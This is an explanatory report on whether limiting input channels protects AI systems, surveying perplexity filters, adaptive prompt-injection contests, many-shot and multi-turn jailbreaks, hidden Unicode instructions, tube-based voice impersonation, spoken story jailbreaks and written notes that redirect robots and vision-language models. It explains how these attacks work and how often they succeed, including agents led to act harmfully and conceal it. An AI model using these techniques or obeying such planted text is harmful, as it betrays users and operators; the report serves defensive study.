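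A perplexity filter restricts the input channel by limiting how many strings can pass. A string of t tokens with a perplexity of at most P has a probability of at least 1/Pᵗ. The probabilities of all strings of that length add up to 1, so at most Pᵗ of them can pass. The best simple cutoff that Alon and Kamfonas found was about 1,000, which leaves up to 10 bits per token, compared with 15.6 without the filter. Even a cutoff of 20, which rejects nearly every possible 20-token string, could leave an attacker about 2⁸⁶ of them to choose from, or 86 bits.

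At first, attackers had trouble finding strings that worked and also got past a perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues changed the GCG search to also reward low perplexity, but this weakened the attack. With the strongest reward at which the attack still worked, only 20% of the strings got past the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues warned that this result might reflect the poor search programs of the time.

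Their caution proved right the following month, when *AutoDAN* (2023) described a search that produces readable text. A perplexity filter that blocked every GCG attempt let every AutoDAN attempt through. The search used only an open model, but 66% of its attempts jailbroke GPT-3.5 and 29% jailbroke GPT-4. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a simplified test in which the model only had to avoid writing one particular word. Perplexity perfectly separated ordinary prompts from attacks until the attackers took the filter into account. Their attacks then had much lower perplexity than ordinary text, so no cutoff could have caught them without also rejecting ordinary prompts.

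Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports that perplexity filtering worked extremely well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones. Such a filter may still be useful for sending odd prompts to a second check, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can write normally. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports attack strings whose perplexity overlapped that of ordinary instructions, but the overlap gave them no advantage against a filter that judged the meaning of the model's output.

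### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues ran what is still the fullest test of text defenses against adaptive attackers, covering 12 defenses in four groups. The attacks' success rates come from different benchmarks, so they show whether each defense broke but can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Kind of defense | Number tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% success on all three |
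| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% success |
| A separate program that detects attacks | 4 | Above 90% success on three, 71% on the fourth |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% success on one; on the other, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

In most of the attacks, a program repeatedly proposes text, scores how close it came to the goal, and revises the promising versions. Nasr and colleagues recommend searching over readable text directly, because gradient methods such as GCG are still unreliable on language models. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task. The detectors missed them because nothing in the wording was clearly harmful, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many legitimate messages.

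Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses by hand. Attacking a system with permission to find its faults is known as red-teaming. The participants found 265 successful attacks on one of the prompt-based defenses and 178 on another. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

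"Collectively" here means that a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it, so the result doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. Still, limiting users to what they can type by hand would not have saved any of the defenses in that comparison. Image attacks are different, because simple programs are far more reliable than people at finding the small changes that fool a classifier.

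### Do newer models hold up better?

Attacks written by hand are much less likely to succeed on a given try against newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models through a web page. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

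People still broke every model, and they kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the contest. Participants could see the whole conversation into which their text would go, which real attackers often can't, but they had only one turn to influence the model.

By fall 2026, attacks from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They take this as a sign that human red-teaming may be nearing its limit. However, the figure comes from replaying old attacks, and Nasr and colleagues had already shown that a fixed set of attacks reveals little. People writing new attacks on the newest models might succeed more often.

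Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger automated attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes and build on one another's best attempts. In each of 100 test scenarios, the attacker could add text to the result of one of the target's tool calls, and it succeeded if the target then made a particular unrelated tool call. With its agents running on Gemini 4 Argon and up to 320 tries per scenario, the attacker succeeded against every model at least some of the time. Argon was also the most robust target, resisting in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, each resisted in one.

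The strength of the attacking AI also mattered. Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios within 150 tries when the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, but in only 87 when they ran on Argon itself. The attacker sent text in both cases, so the channel was the same.

The requested actions were mostly harmless, which probably made the test harder for the defending models, since a model that would follow a stray instruction may still refuse an obviously harmful one. Google's models also ran without their usual outside protections. In a smaller test with those protections turned on, a version of the new attacker using GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, within 25 tries each.

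Training against strong automated attackers seems to help. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against models that were learning to resist it. Its attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. According to *PISmith* (2026), OpenAI used this attacker to train GPT-5.6 and reported several times fewer failures than with the previous model on its hardest test of direct prompt injection.

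Checking a system's output can also stop leaks that the model fails to prevent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets in their instructions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked every secret when they had only their default safety settings, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks.

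### Would a limit on length help?

The best argument for restricting typed input is many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that researchers described in 2024. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant answering requests it should refuse, then adds a new request. Language models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), so with enough examples the model continues the pattern and answers the new request. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) says the attack worked on models from several companies, and the paper repeated the main result on Llama 3.1.

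The result is a power law. If p is the probability that the model gives the harmful reply after n examples, then roughly

−log p = C · n⁻ᵃ

where C and a are positive constants for a given model and task. The left side shrinks toward zero as n grows, which means that p approaches 1. Schaeffer, a co-author of the original study, reports that extra safety training only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. In the formula, such training raises C but leaves a alone. If a were 0.5, doubling C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, which is no obstacle if the prompt has room for them.

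A length limit caps the number of examples an attacker can include. If at most N examples fit, −log p can't fall below C · N⁻ᵃ, so training that raises C gives lasting protection against this attack. A customer-service window that accepts 500 characters has space for only a few short examples. The limit has to cover the whole conversation, though, or the attacker can spread the examples over many messages. Modifying the prompt before the model reads it may also help. Schaeffer mentions that this cut the success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

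A length limit would also hinder attacks that contain no examples of misbehavior. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) describes an attack that places a harmful request within long, harmless passages on a related subject. A filter for such examples would find nothing wrong with those passages, but they would not fit in a short message.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give a more general argument about length. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part. The bad part has a starting weight of α, which may be tiny but not zero. They also assume that the two parts write differently enough that each sentence typical of the bad part is evidence for it, with an average strength of at least β.

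The proof works like updating a belief. The odds in favor of the bad part start near α, and each typical sentence multiplies them by about e^β. After log(1/α)/β sentences the odds are about even, and a few more make the model behave almost entirely like the bad part. To bring its average behavior within ε of the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to 1, the attacker needs a prompt of this many sentences:

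(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Any behavior with a nonzero starting weight α can therefore become likely if the assumptions hold and the prompt is long enough. An attacker needs a longer prompt when α is smaller, which is why Wolf and colleagues say limits on prompt length could in theory act as guardrails.

Their own measurements suggest the limit would have to be very tight. For Llama models, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which means starting weights between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They put β at 5 to 20, so the main term, log(1/α)/β, is between one and six sentences. In a direct test on Llama 2, it was about three. A limit that short would make most chatbots useless. These figures are rough because the researchers had to train a separate model to stand in for the bad part, which nobody can extract from a real model. They also tested attitudes such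 as agreeableness, not dangerous instructions.

Safety training may even shorten the prompt an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in a model with safety training than in one without it. They conjecture that the training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior.

Conversations are harder to limit than single prompts. A model's well-behaved replies become part of the text it reads, and each one is evidence for the good part. An attacker therefore needs more text in total to outweigh those replies, but can spread it over many messages. The theorem allows each message to be somewhat longer than the model's replies, so it doesn't cover systems that accept only much shorter messages.

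Gradual attacks work well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* cites a method that starts with innocent topics and moves toward a forbidden one, succeeding more than 70% of the time. Each message looks harmless by itself, so a limit on message length or a filter that checks one message at a time can easily fail to stop the attack. People also still find multi-turn jailbreaks by hand.

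Single short prompts can work too, as the earlier results on reachability suggest. When Jain and colleagues combined GCG with the reward for low perplexity, 10-token strings succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for 20-token strings. The shorter strings also got past the windowed filter more often. A length limit therefore blocks attacks that need long inputs. It is worthwhile where users have no reason to send long messages, but it doesn't help when an agent has to read long documents that someone else wrote.

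### Would a limit on characters help?

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems, includes invisible characters. An attacker can use them to hide an instruction in a web page or an e-mail. A person reading the text can't see the instruction, but a language model receives the hidden characters and may decode them.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five leading models on invisibly encoded instructions, grading 8,308 outputs. OpenAI's models were more likely to follow one encoding and Anthropic's another, so a filter tested on only one company's models could miss the encoding that works on another's.

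Removing every invisible character blocks this attack completely, because nothing is left to carry the hidden message. The removal has to happen early. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) argues that checks should inspect the raw text before the system converts it to tokens, and recommends banning invisible characters in high-risk settings unless the system displays them openly. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) found that cleaning up web pages and their Unicode made models less likely to follow planted instructions, though it can also make a system miss some relevant material. Cleaning can also damage text in Persian and several Indian scripts, which use invisible characters to control how letters join.

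The measure mainly helps against prompt injection, where the attacker wants to hide text from a human reader. It helps less against jailbreaks, because a user who is trying to jailbreak a chatbot has nobody to hide the text from. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework that strips out invisible characters, does not promise a complete defense, because an attacker can still write the instruction in visible words.

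Stricter character limits have the same problem. Hofer and colleagues restricted their gibberish search to printable ASCII, which is roughly what an English keyboard can produce, and it still reached its 24.1% success rate on Qwen3-4B. Allowing only letters and spaces would block the symbols that many ciphers and gibberish strings use, but an attacker could still type a role-play or a false claim of authority.

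## Can a person attack a speech system with voice alone?

A person can attack a speech system with voice alone, but the chance of success depends heavily on what the system does with the speech. Mimicry rarely fools a system that identifies callers by voice, though talking through a plastic tube works much better. Older voice assistants sometimes acted on nonsense words, or on sentences whose meaning was unrelated to the command they triggered. With language models that accept speech, the simplest method is to put a forbidden request in a story and read it aloud.

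### Impersonation through a tube

A speaker identification system works out who is talking by turning a recording into a list of numbers, called a voiceprint, and finding the closest match among the enrolled people. The usual defenses against impersonation check for traces of a loudspeaker or digital processing, and live speech through a tube does not leave these traces. Ahmed and colleagues chose tubes because they are cheap and easy to find, and because earlier research on wind instruments had described how sound behaves in them.

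The human voice already passes through a kind of tube. The vocal folds produce a buzz that contains many frequencies, and the throat, mouth and nose strengthen some of them and weaken others. The resulting pattern depends partly on the speaker's anatomy, which is one reason voices differ. The air inside a pipe also resonates, at frequencies that depend on the pipe's shape, so speaking through a pipe adds a second filter. If S(f) is the strength of frequency f in the speaker's voice and H(f) is the factor by which the tube strengthens or weakens it, the microphone receives

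M(f) = H(f) · S(f)

An attacker has little control over the source sound, S, but can choose the filter, H, by choosing a tube. The tube also changes the pitch that software estimates from the recording, and identification models are sensitive to pitch. In a test on 2,060 recordings, the tube's properties explained about 55% of the variation in this pitch change.

To choose the tube in advance, a computer simulates how different tubes would alter the attacker's voice, submits the results to the identification system, and looks for a tube whose output the system scores as the victim's voice. The attacker needs no recording of the victim, but does need either the system's scores, which a bank's telephone line would not normally reveal, or the time to try every tube.

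With one tube, or two joined end to end, the attacker can adjust at most three quantities. Even so, each of 91 simulated attackers could pass as an average of 500 of the 7,205 people enrolled in one system and 137 of the 250 enrolled in another. The chance that a suitable tube exists for one particular victim is therefore about 7% in the larger system and 55% in the smaller. The chance may be higher in the smaller system because fewer other enrolled voices could be a closer match than the victim's, though the two systems also differ in design. Even in the larger system, an attacker who will accept any account has hundreds to choose from. Attackers did much better against victims of their own sex, and they could also pass as different victims by saying different sentences.

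Ahmed and colleagues then tested the attack on live speech. Fourteen volunteers read 50 sentences aloud, first normally and then through each of three tubes. On average, 61.61% of the impersonations that the simulation had predicted also worked live, and the rate for individual volunteers ranged from 35% to 78%. Because the figure covers only predicted impersonations, it is not the chance of impersonating a person picked at random.

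Twelve of the volunteers also tried to imitate celebrities without a tube, after watching videos of each one for 5 to 20 minutes. The simulation had predicted that these celebrities could be impersonated with a tube. The volunteers succeeded in 14 of 225 attempts, or 6.2%. Seven never succeeded, and two accounted for 11 of the 14 successes, so some people seem to be better at this than others, and a trained impressionist might do better still.

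The researchers tested five existing detectors on the volunteers' recordings, setting each one to accept all natural speech. The best detector caught only 23% of the tube recordings. After retraining on other tube recordings, it caught 81%, and it still caught 78% when the retraining left out the three tubes that the volunteers used. Another detector improved from 1% to 66%, but caught only 32% when those tubes were left out. The other three missed at least 86% even after retraining. A defender can therefore train a good detector for this attack, but an attacker might get around it with an object that resonates differently.

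A bank could also refuse uncertain matches, since the identification model's confidence was lower when the speaker used a tube. Human listeners would help too, though an automated telephone line has none. When listeners compared a tube recording with the victim's real voice, they thought both were the victim only 16% of the time, and they called 63% of the tube recordings unnatural.

The recordings came from a sound-damped box in a laboratory, with the tube hanging from cords in front of a good microphone. Background noise or a real telephone line could make the attack less reliable. Even so, the experiment shows that confirming a caller is a live person doesn't establish their identity. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that systems use more than the voice to check identity.

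### Nonsense that a machine takes for words

Voice assistants of the late 2010s used speech recognition to turn sound into words, then language understanding to match the words to an action. *Black-Box Attacks via the Speech Interface Using Linguistically Crafted Input* (Bispham, Janse van Rensburg and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that use nonsense words against recognition and misleading phrases against understanding.

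A typical recognizer of that period chose the sequence of words W that made this product as large as possible:

P(sound | W) · P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound, and the second is the probability that someone would say W at all. The recognizer can output only real words, so when it hears nonsense it either picks the nearest real words or returns no transcription. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018), in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, said "voo terg spron" to the assistant three times, and it transcribed the sounds as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom".

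The second factor normally corrects mistakes, but it can also help an attacker. Once the recognizer has mistaken a nonsense syllable for "turn", it treats words that often follow "turn" in commands as more likely and accepts them on less evidence.

The researchers used a program to generate nonsense words that rhymed with the words of five harmless commands, such as turning on a light. A speech synthesizer then read them out. When the researchers fed the results to Google Assistant as audio files, about 2,000 tries produced 15 successes, three for each command. They then put nonsense versions of the wake phrase in front of the nonsense commands and played the combinations aloud. Only 4 of 225 worked, and those 4 did not work reliably when repeated. Of 17 people who listened to a selection of the successful sounds, three recognized one command, and nobody recognized the wake phrase.

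In *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, Bispham (2020) got better results by changing one word of a command at a time and building on the changes that worked. Four of 40 commands succeeded when played aloud, though all four kept some real words. No listener worked out the full command for two of the four.

Software updates did not remove the weakness. When Bispham retested the first set of sounds after six months, 8 of the 15 successful commands had stopped working, but 40 that had failed now worked. A stricter recognizer would not fully solve the problem either. Bispham argues that some nonsense matches a command better than some genuine speech does, so a cutoff that rejects all nonsense would also reject real users.

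These results don't establish that a person could do the same, because a synthesizer produced all the successful sounds. A person could pronounce the words but might not say them consistently enough. An attacker would also have little reason to try unless someone else were listening, since one alone with an assistant could say the command itself.

### Sentences that mean something else

Attacks using misleading phrases have worked with a live human voice. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2019) introduced the idea, and Bispham's thesis gives the details. The first target was a mock banking application for Alexa that could read out a balance, list transactions or pay a bill. Before the application had an option for unrecognized requests, it responded to the word "hedgehogs" by choosing one of these actions. Adding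 the option fixed that, but a user who asked how much ice cream they had still got the account balance.

The hedgehog test shows how a narrow system can be easier to trigger than a broad one. If a system offers only three actions and no "none of these" option, every input triggers one of the three. Offering fewer actions limits the harm an attacker can do, but it may also make each action easier to trigger.

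In the main experiment, ten people wrote phrases meant to trigger 21 joke responses that Amazon had built into Alexa, trying to reuse the words of the original command in a different sense. A person then spoke the phrases to an Echo smart speaker from about two feet away. Bispham counted only the 147 phrases whose main words Alexa transcribed correctly, so that any mistake came from interpreting the words rather than transcribing them. Fifteen of these phrases, or 10%, triggered the joke.

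Of the 40 phrases that contained all the main words of the original command and no others, 10 worked, compared with 5 of the other 107. The assistant seems to have given more weight to which words were present than to what the sentence meant.

The jokes were harmless, but in an informal test beforehand, one phrase led Alexa to add an item to an Amazon shopping basket. *The Security of the Speech Interface* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2020) proposes that assistants check for suspicious input while managing the conversation. Newer assistants built on large language models are much better at using context to interpret a sentence, so the 10% figure probably overstates how often this trick would work today. However, they can also follow a long and persuasive story, which gives attackers a different opening.

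### Telling a story to a language model

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, from May 2026, is the broadest comparison of spoken jailbreaks. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to ten open audio-language models. When the requests were spoken plainly, the models gave substantial help 7.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tried five ways of changing the requests.

For three of these, another language model rewrote each request as a typical written jailbreak, set it within a role-play, or surrounded it with harmless tasks. The other two kept the request but changed how it sounded. One varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, sex and speed, translating the request where needed. The other processed the audio electronically, for example by adding noise or an echo.

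The table gives average success rates with no defense and with each of two defenses. One defense, VoiceShield, is a separate program that screens the audio before the model receives it. The other is a written instruction telling the model to refuse harmful spoken requests. The last column gives the average computing time per request without a defense, including the time to prepare the audio and grade the answer.

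| Attack | No defense | Screening program | Defensive instruction | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Written-style jailbreak, spoken | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 |
| Role-play or story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 |
| Harmless tasks around the request | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 |
| Varied language and manner of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 |
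| Electronic changes to the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 |

The 45.8% and 22.3% figures are not directly comparable with the others. For those two attacks, the researchers made 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked (a best-of-N attack). They tried the story attack only once per request. That attack was also about six times as fast as varying the manner of speaking, so it may be more practical.

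The screening program stopped nearly all of the written-style jailbreaks but did almost nothing against varied speech. The defensive instruction worked better against most attacks. Both defenses made the models refuse more harmless requests, from 17.1% with no defense to 30.7% with screening and 46.1% with the defensive instruction. Some of these requests touched on sensitive subjects, so an ordinary service might see fewer refusals, but a voice assistant that refuses close to half of harmless requests would be of little use. Screening took only about 0.14 seconds, so delay was not the main drawback of either defense.

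Success rates also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Stories worked on 86% of requests to Voxtral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, but on only 5% of requests to Audio Flamingo 3. Varied speech worked on 55% of requests to Audio Flamingo 3, so a developer who tested that model only with stories would have badly underestimated the danger.

### How much of this could one person do?

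All the speech in that comparison came from a synthesizer, so the results show which kinds of human-like speech get past a model, not what one person could achieve. A synthesizer can sound like an elderly Russian man in one attempt and a young Brazilian woman in the next. A real caller can change speed, emotion and perhaps accent, but speaks only a few languages and can't easily sound like a different age or sex.

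The synthesizer could combine languages and manners of speaking in 3,780 ways. Choosing one of them conveys about 12 bits of information, less than a single typed token carries, but that was enough to overcome many refusals. A caller with a narrower range would have fewer combinations to try, but the study doesn't show how many would be enough.

Time would not be much of an obstacle. Each varied request lasted about seven seconds, so a person who could produce all 20 versions would speak for less than two and a half minutes, plus the time for the model's replies. But a human voice cannot make most of the electronic changes, so a system that actually accepted only live speech would block much of that attack.

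The stories averaged 25 seconds when spoken, and anyone could read one aloud from a page, so limiting users to speech does nothing to prevent this attack.

*Now You Hear Me*, the January 2026 study of theatrical and therapeutic delivery, separates the effect of the story from the effect of the voice. It tested stories on GPT-4o Realtime, an older OpenAI model that accepts speech. On one set of 520 harmful requests, the stories succeeded 44% of the time as text, about 48% in a neutral synthetic voice and 58% in the most effective of five speaking styles. The styles drew on psychological research into persuasion and included authoritative and friendly tones.

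The voice made much less difference to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the stories succeeded 86% of the time as text and 89% with the most effective speaking style. The study's headline figure of 98% for Gemini comes from a separate test in which a program repeatedly rewrote the requests. Speech lowered the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni, a smaller open model, from 99% to 85%. This drop doesn't indicate better safety, because the model stopped too early or repeated itself in 87% of the failed spoken attempts that the researchers analyzed, and refused in only 13%.

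Tone of voice had very little effect without a story. When the researchers used blunt harmful requests, an urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. A persuasive voice seems to help mainly when the text is already persuasive.

The study also includes a small test with human speakers, who recorded 20 of the prompts. The table shows how many of these prompts succeeded in each form.

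| Model | Typed text | Plain human reading | Authoritative human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Differences of one or two prompts are too small to show that an authoritative voice helps. Prompts read aloud by people worked about as often as the same prompts typed, so replacing the keyboard with a human voice provided almost no protection against story-based prompts in these tests. Both models are now old, and newer ones resist many written jailbreaks better, so the success rates may no longer apply.

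### An order for 18,000 cups of water

A company can make jailbreaks less rewarding by limiting a speech system to a narrow task. A system that takes food orders doesn't need to answer questions about weapons or have access to anyone's bank account. People can still misuse the system through its intended task.

In 2025, a customer at a Taco Bell drive-through asked the AI order-taker for 18,000 cups of water. The customer needed no special equipment, accent or cover story. Water is a normal drive-through order, and only the number was absurd. Restricting customers to speech, or even to the names of menu items, would not have prevented the request, because honest customers also need to say how many cups they want.

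Taco Bell later expanded automated ordering to about 890 restaurants, so it evidently did not consider this sort of misuse a reason to abandon the system. If ordinary program code capped the number of cups after the model interpreted the order, the same trick would fail however the customer phrased it. The cap would not stop someone from ordering four meals and driving away, because that order sounds exactly like a real one.

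## How much can an attacker do with handwriting, signs and printed objects?

An attacker who can put a note in front of a camera can often redirect an AI system that reads text in images. The note needs no hidden pattern, so anyone with a pen could write it. Attacks that alter pixels need a printer or a digital file. They often fail through a camera or on a model the attacker couldn't practice on, though recent attacks carry over to unfamiliar models better than older ones did.

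### A label on an apple

The best-known early example involves CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on pictures and text together. The Decoder reported that when researchers stuck a handwritten note with the name of a music player on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as the music player. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021), the study that included this example, examined the units inside CLIP, some of which respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. OpenAI describes one unit that responded both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI called these tricks typographic attacks.

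At the time, OpenAI considered the weakness a peculiarity of CLIP, according to The Decoder. It has since turned up in many vision-language models, where it matters more because these models can follow instructions written in an image. CLIP could only match a picture to a label, so a misleading word made it choose the wrong label.

Vision-language models receive an image as activations alongside the user's words. Developers train them to read documents and street signs, so the activations also convey any legible text in the scene. Nothing reliably marks that text as part of the scene rather than the request. Anyone who can place an object in the camera's view can therefore give the model text, even if the system has no keyboard.

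A handwriting-only system has the same problem if a vision-language model reads the page. An attacker can write out the same stories and false claims of authority that work when typed. Moving a request into a picture may even help the attacker. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested FigStep, an older attack that puts part of a harmful request into an image of text. It succeeded on an average of 67% of requests across five open models, compared with 41% for the plain requests, although it did worse than the plain requests on one model. The images were digital files with neat lettering, so the success rates for handwriting could be lower.

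A designer could instead use a handwriting recognizer that passes only characters to the language model. This would discard drawings, layout and pixel patterns, much as transcription discards tone of voice, but the words would still reach the model.

### Notes that redirect a robot

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (August 2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues measured how often a written note could change a robot's plan. They set up a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three colored baskets, and placed a printed note below the baskets. A vision-language model received a photograph taken from above and a command to put a fruit in the blue basket. It then had to name the item it would pick up and the basket it would use. An attack succeeded if the plan matched the instruction on the note.

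The researchers tested 20 notes with three tabletop arrangements, three wordings of the command and three models, repeating every combination ten times. A harmless greeting, used as a control, never caused the kind of error the attacks were meant to cause. The table gives the average success rate for each kind of note.

| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
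| Resembled an ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proposed a different sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claimed to come from an operator or a safety system | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradicted the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

Claims of authority worked best, as they often do in typed jailbreaks. Rearranging the table made little difference, which suggests that the wording mattered more than how the scene looked.

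A more detailed command made the robot easier to redirect. When the command named only the destination, the attack's success rate was 19% on GPT-4o and 21% on Gemini. When the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, the rate rose to 32% and 41%. Notes with a different rule never worked unless the command stated a rule for them to replace.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model mentioned the note when explaining its plan, which shows that it had read the note. The explanation doesn't prove how the model reached its decision, because it came after the choice of basket in the required answer.

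Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to its attending less to text in the scene, and warn that a more noticeable note might defeat it. But Qwen apparently also rejected a larger share of the notes it read. It mentioned the note in roughly 24% of attack trials, compared with 35% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini. When it did mention the note, it complied only about 21% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 58% for Gemini.

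The researchers then tried three defenses. In the first, they told the model to ignore any instructions in the scene. In the second, they asked the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan followed the original command, and let it correct the plan. In the third, they used text-detection software to cover all writing in the photograph before the model received it.

| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
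|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper describes these defenses as 75–100%, 85–100% and 100% effective, respectively. These percentages measure how much each defense reduces successful attacks compared with no defense, so a defense that is 75% effective on GPT-4o still lets through about one attack in 15. With the most detailed command, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time, despite the instruction to ignore them.

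Covering the text stopped all 5,400 attacks, but they came from only 60 photographs, with the note always in the same place. The researchers didn't rewrite the notes to get around the defenses. An adaptive attacker would, and might look for lettering that the model can read but the text detector misses. No robot arm moved during the experiment, so it measured only whether the attacks led to bad plans.

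### Signs for a vehicle and for smart glasses

A real attacker may not know what the user will ask or be able to test a sign on the target. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) presents an attack designed for this situation. It assumes the attacker knows little about the target beyond its public name. The attacker has a language model write many candidate texts, then uses an openly available model to find the one that is easiest to read in simulated scenes.

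The chosen signs were tested on a small ground vehicle that sent camera images to a vision-language model for navigation. They succeeded 80% of the time on Llama 3.2 90B and 92% to 98% of the time on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though all six models are now old.

These rates are much higher than the robot study's averages, partly because Ling and colleagues chose one promising text, while Samarakoon and colleagues averaged over 20 notes. The best note succeeded 80% of the time across the three models. Ling and colleagues also used an easier test, counting an attack as successful if the reply contained a particular word. A model that mentioned the word while refusing to obey the sign would have counted as fooled.

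Physical conditions made a large difference. The table gives the range of success rates across the six models.

| What changed | Favorable condition | Unfavorable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81–99% at 1 meter | 5–36% at 5 meters |
| Viewing angle | 67–99% from straight ahead | 3–31% at 60 degrees |
| Blur from rough ground | 67–99% with a clear image | 25–55% with a blurry one |
| Light | 61–100% by day | 55–97% at night |

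The paper describes the attack as highly robust to viewing angle, but its results support that only up to about 45 degrees. Distance may protect a moving vehicle less than the table suggests, because as it drives toward a sign it will eventually get close enough to read it.

Some of these limits come from the models' limited ability to read text in images, and could disappear as the models improve. In one simulated city, tilting the text by 45 degrees cut attack success rates from 72–98% to 36–61%, although volunteers rated the tilted text perfectly clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the hardest model to attack in simulation, with success rates of 16–35%. Ling and colleagues suggest this was because it was relatively poor at reading text in images.

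Li, Wang and colleagues used a stricter test in *Devil in the Lens* (July 2026). They put up printed instructions in rooms and took more than 200 photographs there through Meta smart glasses. They then gave the photographs to 12 models in six scenarios, such as a visually impaired user asking whether the way ahead is safe. For example, when a sign was meant to make the model reverse the direction to an exit, the attack counted only if the model gave the wrong direction without saying that it came from the sign.

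The most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, failed every time in three of the six scenarios: describing a scene, giving directions and judging safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 never gave wrong directions and failed the safety scenario 23% of the time. Distance again mattered most. As it grew from 1 to 2.5 meters, the attack's success rate fell from 67% to 29% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to zero on GPT-4o. Dim light and a slanted view had smaller effects.

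Larger models were often easier to attack, perhaps because they read small text better. At 1 meter, the signs worked 7% of the time on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 67% of the time on one with 235 billion. Size wasn't the only factor, though, since the signs worked only 14% of the time at that distance on Claude Sonnet 4, a capable model.

A wearer might notice an English instruction taped to a wall and distrust the answer. Li and colleagues therefore also tried signs in languages the wearer might not know, and signs in fluorescent ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The fluorescent signs need special equipment, but anyone who knows another language could write the foreign-language ones by hand.

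Covering all text is a poor defense for glasses that help people read signs. Li and colleagues built a filter that finds each piece of text, has a language model rate how much it resembles a malicious instruction, and blurs only the suspicious pieces. On Qwen3-VL-235B, it cut the three 100% rates to between 12% and 15%. Ling and colleagues found that covering all text gave the best protection but also hid useful signs. Covering only text with suspicious keywords let more attacks succeed, because a malicious sign doesn't need to contain such words.

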